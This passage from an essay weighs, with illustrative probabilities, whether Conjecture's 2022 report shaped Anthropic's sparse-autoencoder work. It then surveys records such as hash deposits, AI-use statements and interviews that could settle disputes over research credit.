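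Robert Huben, a co-author of the September paper, published *Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours* three days after Anthropic's paper came out. He wrote that both teams "follow the lead" of Conjecture's report, but that he didn't know how directly it had inspired Anthropic. He had first-hand knowledge only of his own team, which confirmed in its paper that the report had motivated the work.

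Huben also believed that both teams were pleasantly surprised to find each other doing similar work. If they were, it was probably well before October, since Hume had publicly described Anthropic's work and the June post had mentioned Bricken's replication.

In a later review of the interim report, Sharkey wrote that both papers "used the method identified in the post" or a slight modification of it. He thought the report had probably saved this whole line of research between 0.1 months (about three days) and 4 months. Sharkey had supervised the September paper, so his account and Huben's aren't independent of each other. Both men also had some interest in the report being seen as important, though Sharkey's estimate was modest.

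Another reviewer first confused the order of the papers and, after Sharkey objected, rewrote the comment to say that Anthropic had "built on" the interim report. Someone who reads only the corrected version might think the reviewer already knew the history.

### Was Anthropic already working on it?

A lab's claim that it already had a result is usually weak evidence, for the reasons given in the discussion of unpublished work. Hume's claim is stronger than most because he made it months before Anthropic had a paper to defend, and in front of the researchers with the most reason to object. He said his team had tried artificial data with uncorrelated, equally common features, and small networks trained on images of handwritten digits. He also listed several things in Conjecture's report that his team hadn't tried, which someone exaggerating Anthropic's lead would have been less likely to do.

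The October paper's statement of contributions matches his account. It mentions early experiments on toy problems and small digit-recognition models, and names Hume as the leader of an early version of the project. This is weak corroboration, since the statement comes from the same team. Conjecture's researchers provide a hint from outside the team, saying they had talked to "a couple of other researchers" who were already working on the problem.

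Anthropic began training autoencoders for this purpose either before it saw Conjecture's work or afterwards. Suppose a comment like Hume's is 20 times as likely if Anthropic began before. (This figure and the others used to weigh the evidence below are illustrative assumptions.) A reader who started at even odds would then be about 95% confident that Anthropic began before seeing Conjecture's work.

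A ratio of 20 is reasonable if Hume commented within a few days, because a team starting from nothing could hardly have run all those experiments in that time. If he commented in April, a team that had started in December could have run them, so a ratio of 3 might be fairer, and the reader would end at 75%. Someone who started at odds of 3 to 1 against prior work would end at 87% with the higher ratio and 50% with the lower one. But such low starting odds are hard to justify, because Anthropic had named dictionary learning as a strategy three months before Conjecture's report.

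The evidence for prior internal work is therefore strong, but Hume didn't claim that Anthropic already had the October result. He said his team had seen signs of the right number of features in artificial data but not yet in real data, and he considered this an important unsolved problem.

### Did Conjecture change Anthropic's course?

Anthropic could have started on its own and still relied more on autoencoders because of Conjecture's results. Bricken is the main link between the two. Conjecture's researchers thanked him for comments on the interim report, he had replicated the report's results by June 2023, and he is the first author of the October paper. According to that paper, he "initially implemented and advocated for" sparse autoencoders as an approach to dictionary learning.

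This establishes that Anthropic was exposed to Conjecture's findings, but not how, because none of these documents gives the date Bricken joined Anthropic. If he joined after December 2022, he may have brought the findings with him. If he was already there, someone at Anthropic knew of them before the public did. In either case, Hume's comment makes it unlikely that Anthropic first thought of autoencoders because of Bricken's contact with Conjecture.

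Bricken and colleagues give their own reasons for choosing the method. They had trained models to avoid superposition and found that single neurons still responded to unrelated things. They had also tried several classic forms of dictionary learning. They preferred autoencoders partly because these could handle very large datasets, a strength Conjecture had also pointed out. They also worried that a more powerful method might find features in the data that the model itself couldn't use, a reason that does not appear in Conjecture's report.

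The table applies the four explanations given at the start to Anthropic's decision to concentrate on sparse autoencoders. "Use" here means that Conjecture's work made Anthropic rely on sparse autoencoders more than it otherwise would have. Each percentage is the assumed probability of making that observation if the explanation is true.

| Observation | Use | Parallel work | Common source | Late discovery |
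|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conjecture names Anthropic's superposition research as its motivation | 60% | 2% | 90% | 60% |
| Hume reports similar work at Anthropic | 20% | 30% | 30% | 2% |
| Bricken replicates Conjecture's results by June 2023 | 30% | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| The October paper credits Conjecture for its focus on autoencoders | 50% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| **Probability of the explanation, from equal starting odds** | 72% | 1% | 27% | Under 1% |

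Parallel work without a common source is very unlikely, because *Toy Models* prompted both groups' work. Late discovery does not fit the evidence either, because Bricken had read Conjecture's work by the time Hume commented, when Anthropic was still working on toy problems. Both conclusions hold under any reasonable change to the figures.

Plausible changes to the probabilities would put common source ahead of use. A team that was already training autoencoders might well replicate a neighbouring group's results to check its own code, and might credit that group out of courtesy. Someone who has replicated a result is also more likely to remember to cite it, so the replication and the credit aren't fully independent observations. Suppose we raise the probability of the replication from 10% to 20% under parallel work and common source, and the probability of the credit from 25% to 40% under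 every explanation except use. Use then falls to 45%, and common source rises to 54%.

Bricken could narrow this range by saying what he learned from the replication. If it persuaded him to argue for autoencoders inside Anthropic, Anthropic owes Conjecture more than the October paper acknowledges. If he had already argued for them, the replication was a useful check. The October paper's related-work section lists the outside replications but not his, so someone who read only that paper wouldn't know to ask him about it.

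### Dead neurons and other details

Hume's comment also seems useful for tracing influence on the details. A dead neuron is a unit in the autoencoder that no longer activates on any input, so training can't adjust it and it stays dead. In tests on artificial data, Conjecture's researchers found that dead neurons appeared when the autoencoder had too many features or the sparsity penalty was too strong, and they suggested counting them to choose both settings. Hume listed this among the things his team "hadn't looked at".

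Less than ten months after Conjecture's report, Bricken and colleagues published a procedure for reviving dead neurons, which they call resampling:

1. At four points during training, find the neurons that have not activated in the previous 12,500 steps.
2. Measure how badly the autoencoder does on each of 819,200 inputs.
3. For each dead neuron, pick one of these inputs at random, strongly favouring those with the largest losses.
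4. Reset the neuron so that it responds weakly to inputs like that one, and continue training.

Conjecture used dead neurons as a diagnostic and didn't propose a way to revive them. Its work may still have alerted Anthropic to the problem, but its researchers called dead neurons a classic problem with this kind of unit, so Hume's team could easily have run into them without help. Hume's remark came in a passage about choosing the number of features, and he may have meant only that his team hadn't used dead neurons for that purpose.

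Other teams had the same problem. When Cunningham and colleagues applied their method to layers of neurons, many features never activated. In an autoencoder with twice as many features as the layer had neurons, fewer than half might be active enough for the automated test. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues still found that about 65% of the features in their largest autoencoder were dead. Bricken could also draw on his own earlier research, which the October paper cites when discussing what makes neurons die.

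If Anthropic's paper had a 90% chance of dealing with dead neurons with Conjecture drawing attention to them, and a 70% chance without that help, the likelihood ratio would be about 1.3, which would raise the probability that Conjecture helped from 50% to 56%. If the chance without help were only 20%, the ratio would be 4.5 and the probability 82%. Given how often other teams met the problem, 70% is much easier to defend. Reading Conjecture's report also didn't automatically lead to resampling. The September team knew the report well, but their paper has no procedure for reviving dead neurons.

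The three groups made several other design choices that a reader can compare.

| Design choice | Conjecture, December 2022 | Cunningham and colleagues, September 2023 | Bricken and colleagues, October 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights for detecting and rebuilding a feature | Separate | Shared | Separate |
| Bias terms (learned constants) | For detection only | For detection only | For detection, plus one subtracted from the input and added back to the output |
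| Sparsity penalty | Divided by the number of features | Not divided | Not divided |
| Training examples for the autoencoder | Probably too few | 5–50 million | 8 billion |
| Dead neurons | Counted as a diagnostic | Reported | Revived |

Anthropic and Conjecture both used separate weights, while Cunningham's team mainly used shared ("tied") weights. Similar designs are not a reliable measure of debt, since they would imply that Anthropic owed more to Conjecture than Cunningham's team did, even though Sharkey supervised that team. The difference in weights is better explained by which parts of their models the groups studied. Conjecture and Anthropic examined layers of neurons, while Cunningham's team mostly examined the residual stream, the running total that each layer of a model reads and adds to. When Cunningham's team tried layers of neurons, separate weights preserved more features.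 Anthropic could therefore have arrived at separate weights by experiment, and a likelihood ratio of 1.1 in favour of Conjecture's influence seems generous enough.

Bricken and colleagues say that observations by Hobbhahn, an outside researcher who had replicated some of Anthropic's earlier findings, motivated the tests behind the additional bias. This is one of the paper's clearest acknowledgements of a debt to outside work, and it shows that the team was willing to credit outsiders even for a small component that most readers would never notice. For the question of Conjecture's influence, a ratio of 0.9 seems about right.

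Sharkey later said that dividing the sparsity penalty by the number of features had been a mistake. If Anthropic's paper had made the same odd choice, that would have been good evidence of copying. Its absence is weaker evidence against copying, because the first text of Conjecture's report left the division out of the formula and the original code was proprietary, so Bricken could have replicated the results without learning of it. A likelihood ratio of 0.8 for the absence takes this into account.

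The amount of training data is weak evidence either way. Sharkey suspected that Conjecture had used too little, but a lab with far more computing power would probably have used more regardless of what he thought, so we can treat the ratio as 1.

The combined ratio, including dead neurons, is:

1.1 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 1.3 ≈ 1.03

After this update, a reader who started at even odds that Conjecture influenced the details of Anthropic's autoencoder would be at about 51%. Replacing the 1.3 with the less plausible 4.5 gives 78%. Nearly all of the increase depends on that one assumption, so the question remains open.

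### Debts in both directions

Anthropic's influence on the outside researchers is better documented. Conjecture's researchers open their summary by citing Anthropic's results on superposition as the reason for their search. They also tested an idea from an earlier paper by Bricken and others, that adding noise to the inputs makes an autoencoder learn sparse features. It worked on their artificial data, but they dropped it because the noise level was harder to set than the penalty. Cunningham and colleagues relied on both *Toy Models* and Conjecture's report, so some of Anthropic's influence on them came through Conjecture.

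Neither company invented sparse autoencoders. Bricken and colleagues cite an earlier paper by Subramanian and others that used one on word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words. Both they and Cunningham's team cite Yun and colleagues, who had applied dictionary learning to a transformer in 2021. Both teams therefore cited some of the older research on language models that, as Saphra and Wiegreffe complain, newer interpretability researchers often overlook. Conjecture's main contribution was evidence that a very simple autoencoder could recover features in superposition.

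The September and October papers appeared less than five weeks apart, and Anthropic's work had begun long before the first was published. But the teams had been in contact. Cunningham and colleagues thank Adam Jermyn, a core contributor to the October paper, for feedback on earlier versions of theirs. Bricken and colleagues thank four of the five September authors, among other readers, for comments that "greatly improved" their work. Both teams also used OpenAI's automated test, so their similar ways of judging features come from a third group's research.

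In the October paper, Bricken and colleagues also cited the September results, alongside preliminary results of their own, as a reason for optimism that the method would work on larger models. By the time they scaled the method up, in May 2024, Cunningham had joined them. His September paper had by then appeared at ICLR with the authors in a different order, as Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024), so a careless reader could count it as two works.

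*Scaling Monosemanticity* examines the residual stream, as Cunningham's earlier work did, whereas Anthropic's October paper examined a layer of neurons. Templeton and colleagues explain that the residual stream is smaller and so takes less compute to study, and that using it should reduce the problem of features spread across several layers. Anthropic had also mentioned it as a possible target in October 2023. The reference list can't show whether Cunningham argued for the change or his new colleagues settled on it without him.

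## Records that can tell debt from coincidence

Much of what outsiders know about Anthropic's early work on sparse autoencoders comes from a forum comment and a contributions statement. Similar records may exist for other disputes. The table shows how much each kind of record can help a reader judge whether a lab used academic work, worked in parallel, drew on the same source, or discovered the academic work late.

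| Record | What it can separate | How it can mislead | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared arbitrary details | Use or common source from unconnected parallel work | Authors can change a detail before publishing | Anyone, if code and data are public |
| Position of a reference | Use from late discovery, weakly | Authors choose where to put it | Anyone |
| Talk records, emails and AI prompts | Early exposure from late exposure; sometimes a common source | Either side can release only what helps it | Both groups, event organisers, AI companies |
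| Acknowledgements and statements of origin | All four, if specific and true | Authors can forget or omit things | Anyone |
| Internal documents and code histories | Use from the other three | The lab can select or alter them | The lab |
| Interviews | All four in principle | Memory and self-interest | The people involved |

### Shared arbitrary details

Two papers on the same problem will agree on many points simply because those choices are sensible. If they agree on something arbitrary, coincidence is a poorer explanation. Let q be the chance that a team choosing for itself would pick a particular value, and c the chance that a team borrowing the method would keep the value it found. If a borrower that doesn't keep the value chooses for itself, the likelihood ratio for borrowing over independent work is:

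(c + (1 − c)q) / q

In an invented example, a lab's method and an earlier preprint's method both flag an answer as false when a score passes a cut-off. Half of all borrowers would keep the original cut-off, and the rest would choose one as independent teams do. If 60% of independent teams would choose 0.5, a match at 0.5 is about 1.3 times as likely if the lab borrowed the method as if it didn't (0.8 / 0.6). If only 1% would choose 0.37, a match at 0.37 is about 50 times as likely (0.505 / 0.01). A reader who began at a 20% probability of borrowing would go to 25% after a match at 0.5, or to about 93% after a match at 0.37. If the preprint used 0.37 and the lab used a different cut-off, the odds of borrowing would only halve, because half of all borrowers would choose their own cut-off.

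The calculation depends heavily on the assumption that 1% of independent teams would use 0.37. If 0.37 is the default in a popular code library, perhaps 30% would, and the ratio falls to about 2.2. Shared errors can be weak evidence for the same reason. Two papers that both cite the non-existent article Zhu and colleagues mention could have copied the reference from any of hundreds of other papers. Dead neurons were weak evidence in the sparse-autoencoder case because other teams encountered them too.

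A critic who compares enough settings can also find an odd match by chance. If they compare fifty settings across two papers, and each has a 1% chance of matching by accident, the chance of at least one accidental match is about 39%. The critic should therefore say how many settings they compared.

Shared data is weak evidence of debt when the data is public. Both groups in the data-filtering case used WMDP, which anyone can download. A lab's use of a dataset that its makers had shown to only five people would be much stronger evidence. Two programs with the same odd bug probably have a common source, but that source may be a third program that both teams copied.

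A lab can hide a borrowing by rounding a copied value such as 0.37 to 0.4, provided it notices that 0.37 looks odd. A university group would find it much harder to fake a match, because it can't edit the lab's paper, and arXiv would keep the earlier version if the group edited its own.

### Where a reference stands

Bryan and colleagues found that references in a patent's text predict firms' reported use of public research better than references on its front page. In *Beyond the front page*, Verluise, Cristelli and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison for references from one patent to another, using 49.5 million references from the text of American patents and applications and about 266 million from the front pages.

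Patents cited in the text were more similar in content to the citing patent than those cited on the front page, with a median similarity of 0.80 against 0.71. Compared with references added by examiners, references in the text were about 7 percentage points more likely to link patents from the same country, while applicants' front-page references were only about 2 points more likely to do so.

The researchers also surveyed patent attorneys, who see where references come from. The attorneys estimated that inventors supply 29–38% of the references to other patents in a patent's text, and 20–29% of those that applicants submit for the front page. A reference to a patent is therefore more likely to come from the inventor if it appears in the text, but even there most come from someone else. For references to scientific papers, the estimates were closer, at 54–57% in the text and 50–57% of those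 submitted for the front page.

A harder test used inventors who died after applying for a patent but before receiving it. If references reflect knowledge that people pass on, references to the patent from near the dead inventor's home should fall relative to those from near the surviving co-inventors. Within 30 miles, front-page references fell by 15–25% and references in the text by 9–15%. Verluise and colleagues suggest that front-page references include more marginal work that people hear about through local contacts. If so, even a marginal reference can reflect real contact, and its place in the document is not a good reason to dismiss it.

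Marx and Fuegi found that patents' references to scientific articles were more geographically diverse in the text than on the front page, while the reverse was true of references to other patents. The closest equivalent in a lab's safety paper is the distinction between references in the methods section and those in the related-work section. A citation in the methods section should be stronger evidence that the lab used the earlier work rather than discovering it late, because authors can add a sentence on related work just before publishing but can't as easily rebuild a method. The patent results suggest that the effect is modest.

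### One talk, one AI model and two proofs

On 23 July 2026 two teams posted proofs of the same result in quantum cryptography, Prabhanjan Ananth and Amit Sahai first and Seyoon Ragavan three hours and eighteen minutes later. The problem was to encrypt a message so that an eavesdropper can't split it into two versions that both become readable once the key is revealed. UCSB's *An Open Quantum Encryption Problem, Solved Twice in One Day* describes how it happened.

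The gap between the preprints is far too short for either team to have started from the other's, but the dates don't explain why the two proofs appeared so close together. Both teams had heard the problem raised in the same talk at the Simons Institute in Berkeley earlier that month. In a sense they also shared a source for the answer, since both credited the same AI model with the central idea.

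A talk leaves records that neither team controls, such as a programme, slides or a video. These can establish what the speaker said and when. An attendance list shows who could have heard it, though people on the list may have skipped the session or stopped listening.

Emails are useful because both the sender and the recipient have a copy, so neither can easily change or hide it alone. In this case Ragavan sent a draft to Yao-Ting Lin, one of Ananth's doctoral students. Lin heard about the other proof in a meeting the same afternoon and put the teams in touch. UCSB says that neither team had known of the other. If anyone doubted this, the email's date would show whether the draft could have reached Ananth before he posted, though not whether Lin had opened it.

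The teams later combined their work in *Unconditional Unclonable Encryption*. Another group, Coladangelo, Liu and Xie (2026), then extended it in *Unclonable encryption from BB84 states*. They write that GPT-5.6 Ultra discovered their result and that their prompts included the papers by Ananth and Sahai and by Ragavan, which is an unusually direct record of exposure. A saved prompt shows which document went into the work and when, which a reference list doesn't. But the absence of such a prompt is only weak evidence that a team worked independently, since the outside paper may have been in the model's training data or turned up in a web search.

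Scientific American wrote that the two proofs raise new questions about what counts as independent discovery. The proofs also weaken the argument that shared arbitrary details are evidence of borrowing. If two teams get a cut-off of 0.37 from the same model, they will share an odd value without either having seen the other's work.

### Saying where an idea came from

In most papers, the acknowledgements and contribution statements come closest to explaining where the work came from. In the sparse-autoencoder case, they helped mainly by showing whom to ask. They are weaker evidence of what people shared with each other. *Pauli Encodings & Unclonable Encryption*, a July 2026 paper on a related problem, thanks Anne Broadbent, who co-wrote a competing paper, for "insightful discussions", which shows that discussions took place but not when or about what.

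The same paper, *Pauli Encodings & Unclonable Encryption* (2026), also contains a rarer kind of record, a dated statement of origin. It says that the idea of generalising an earlier encryption scheme "originated with the authors from May 2026", two months before the twin proofs. Other researchers describe the paper's relation to those proofs in different ways. In *Unconditional Unclonable Encryption*, Ananth, Ragavan and Sahai (2026) say that the *Pauli Encodings* authors worked "concurrently and independently". *Decisional Monogamy-of-Entanglement for Coset States and Applications to Unclonable Cryptography* (2026) says that *Pauli Encodings* generalises Ananth and Sahai's proof. Both descriptions could be right about different parts of the paper, because the statement of origin dates the idea for the scheme but doesn't say when the authors found each proof.

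The statement appears under the heading "Use of AI", and that is where most such statements now appear. Several conferences have begun to ask authors what a machine contributed:

- AISTATS, a machine-learning and statistics conference, requires an AI Use Statement in every submission for its 2027 meeting and rejects papers without one. Authors must disclose substantive help with hypotheses, concepts and research methods, among other things.
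- FOCS, a conference on theoretical computer science, asked authors in 2026 to name any AI tool that materially affected a paper's content and the parts it affected. ITCS, another conference in that field, is adopting a similar policy.
- The American Finance Association's *Call for Papers* for a special session in 2027 on papers written with AI asks authors to document their initial inputs and their full workflow.

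A proposal from the International Science Council (2026) would go further by setting a global standard for disclosing AI's role in any task that might affect a paper's results, interpretation or reporting.

The better formats divide a paper into parts. *FPT iff PTIME for Homomorphism Problems on Sparse-Incidence and Bounded-Independence Patterns* (2026) uses a format from a Simons Institute working group that lists AI use separately for asking the research question, coming up with the approach and developing the proof. The entries are "no" for the first two and "yes" for the third, with a note that GPT-6 Astra proposed the statement of one lemma. *From Formulation to Articulation* (2026), a survey of AI-assisted results in information theory, also favors describing how each solution arose and how the authors checked it over giving the whole paper a single label. This approach also suits intellectual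 debt, which can cover only part of a paper.

None of these rules covers whether the idea came from another research group. *SWE-Proof* (2026) states that its authors didn't use generative AI to propose or refine hypotheses. A lab that had taken its hypothesis from a university preprint could truthfully write the same. NeurIPS and ICML require authors to cite work that influenced them, but no conference or journal rule from 2025 or 2026 appears to address when authors learned of similar work. The Simons format would need only one more line to cover ideas from outside groups.

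Even honest authors may find it hard to trace where an idea came from. *Removing spurious minima for planar features by skip connections* (2026) reports that its authors reconstructed and wrote the main proof ideas largely by hand, but adds that this doesn't make the ideas exclusively human. A researcher who works out a colleague's suggestion in their own notation may have the same trouble and less reason to notice it.

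### Internal documents and hash deposits

A lab's planning notes, experiment logs and code histories could settle many disputes. A plan that cites a preprint as its starting point is close to proof that the lab used it. If the preprint first appears in the notes after the main experiments, it is more likely that the lab discovered it late. If a plan from before the preprint's release lists the same method as the next thing to try, that suggests the lab would have tried it even without the preprint.

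Outsiders can't see these documents, and a lab that releases some of them will choose those that help its case. The papers that confirmed GCHQ's secret discoveries were convincing partly because they were detailed, but few labs will publish files like that to win an argument about credit.

AI systems that carry out research can produce such records automatically. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026) archives the complete record of one example run, including the input, a log of events, the raw output of each tool and the final report. The archive comes with a list of "hashes", short codes computed from the files. If anyone changes a file, it will no longer match its listed hash. Readers can't tell from the list whether the researchers left out other runs.

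A hash can also let a lab prove that it had a document without publishing it:

1. The lab puts its method, results and code in a file and adds a long random string, so that nobody can identify the contents by guessing.
2. It computes the file's hash.
3. It posts the hash somewhere that an outside party dates, such as a public archive.
4. If a dispute arises, it releases the file, and anyone can recompute the hash and compare.

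A lab can deposit a file's hash without revealing the work, because nobody can feasibly recover a file from its hash. The hash also stops the lab from later producing a different file and claiming it was the original, because nobody can feasibly make two different files with the same hash.

Anthropic used this method in April 2026 for software vulnerabilities that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found. It couldn't describe the vulnerabilities until the software's makers had fixed them, so it posted 15 hashes of reports and working attacks and promised to publish the files later. Anthropic concedes in a footnote that a hash proves nothing about the files' contents, which "could be empty", so readers can't tell whether the files support its claims until it publishes them.

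Outsiders can use hashes too. In a forum thread called *some sha 256 hashes* (2026), a researcher posted the hash of a draft paper on 6 August, before asking an AI model to comment on it. The researcher wanted proof in case the result later turned up as "AI generated". A reader doubted that this could track where the draft went, since a summary or even a partial copy of the file would not match the hash. The reader is right, but the hash could still show that the researcher had the result first. It could not show that a later paper came from the draft.

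A deposit proves that the document existed by the date of deposit. It doesn't prove that the depositor wrote it, that its claims are true, or that the lab hadn't seen outside work. A lab could read a preprint, write up the method and deposit the hash within days. If the deposit came before the preprint's release, the lab can't have taken the file's contents from the public preprint, but it could still have heard a talk or seen a draft.

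A lab could also cherry-pick from its deposits. Suppose it deposits 500 short speculative notes a year, and each has a 1% chance of resembling something that outsiders later publish. It can expect five matches. If it opens those five and keeps the other 495 sealed, it will look far-sighted. It could even deposit one note predicting that a method will work and another predicting that it will fail, then open only the correct one.

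A full set of results, with data and code, is much harder to produce in bulk than a page of guesses, so it deserves more weight. Labs could also number their deposits and promise to open all of them after, say, three years. Anthropic has made a similar promise to release every file behind its 15 hashes, so readers will notice if one never appears. Combining all of a lab's notes into a single weekly hash would hide how busy the lab is, but would make cherry-picking easier unless the lab also disclosed how many notes each hash covered.

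### Asking the researchers

Interviews can reveal what nobody wrote down, such as a conversation over lunch. The survey of R&D managers recorded consulting and joint projects that mostly do not appear in patent references.

Lab researchers asked whether they used a preprint have reputations at stake, and they reconstruct the past from what they know now. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40% of those who used it would say so, while 5% of those who hadn't would say they had, out of courtesy or confusion. An admission would raise a reader's confidence that the preprint was used from 50% to about 89%. A denial would lower it only to about 39%, because 60% of those who used the preprint would also deny it. Admissions therefore deserve much more weight than denials. The university group has the opposite interest, so its most informative answer is that the lab probably didn't use its work.

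An interviewer can reduce these problems by speaking to people separately and asking what they remember before showing them any documents. "What were you planning to run in the week before the preprint came out?" is a better question than "Did the preprint influence you?", because someone can check the answer against a calendar or an experiment log. People who have left the lab may be franker, if their contracts allow it, though some will have grievances.

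### Cost, secrecy and legal risk

Computing a hash takes seconds. Most of the work is in keeping complete records and checking them for trade secrets and personal information before release. A statement of origin takes less work, but on a paper with thirty authors somebody has to ask all thirty what they had read and when. A rule that covered every related paper would produce long, defensive lists, so it would make sense to limit it to the two or three closest.

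Secrecy is a stronger argument against publishing documents than against depositing their hashes, because a hash reveals only that a document exists. A statement of origin could expose an unannounced project or a confidential partner, but authors could omit the partner's name and still give the date they learned of the outside work.

The legal objection is more serious. If citing a patent can help its owner argue wilful infringement, a signed statement that a lab learned of a patented method in March and changed its own in April could help more. Internal logs carry a similar risk, since a court may order a company to hand them over. A lab's lawyers may therefore prefer vague acknowledgements even when its researchers have nothing to hide. This makes a refusal to give dates only weak evidence of a debt.
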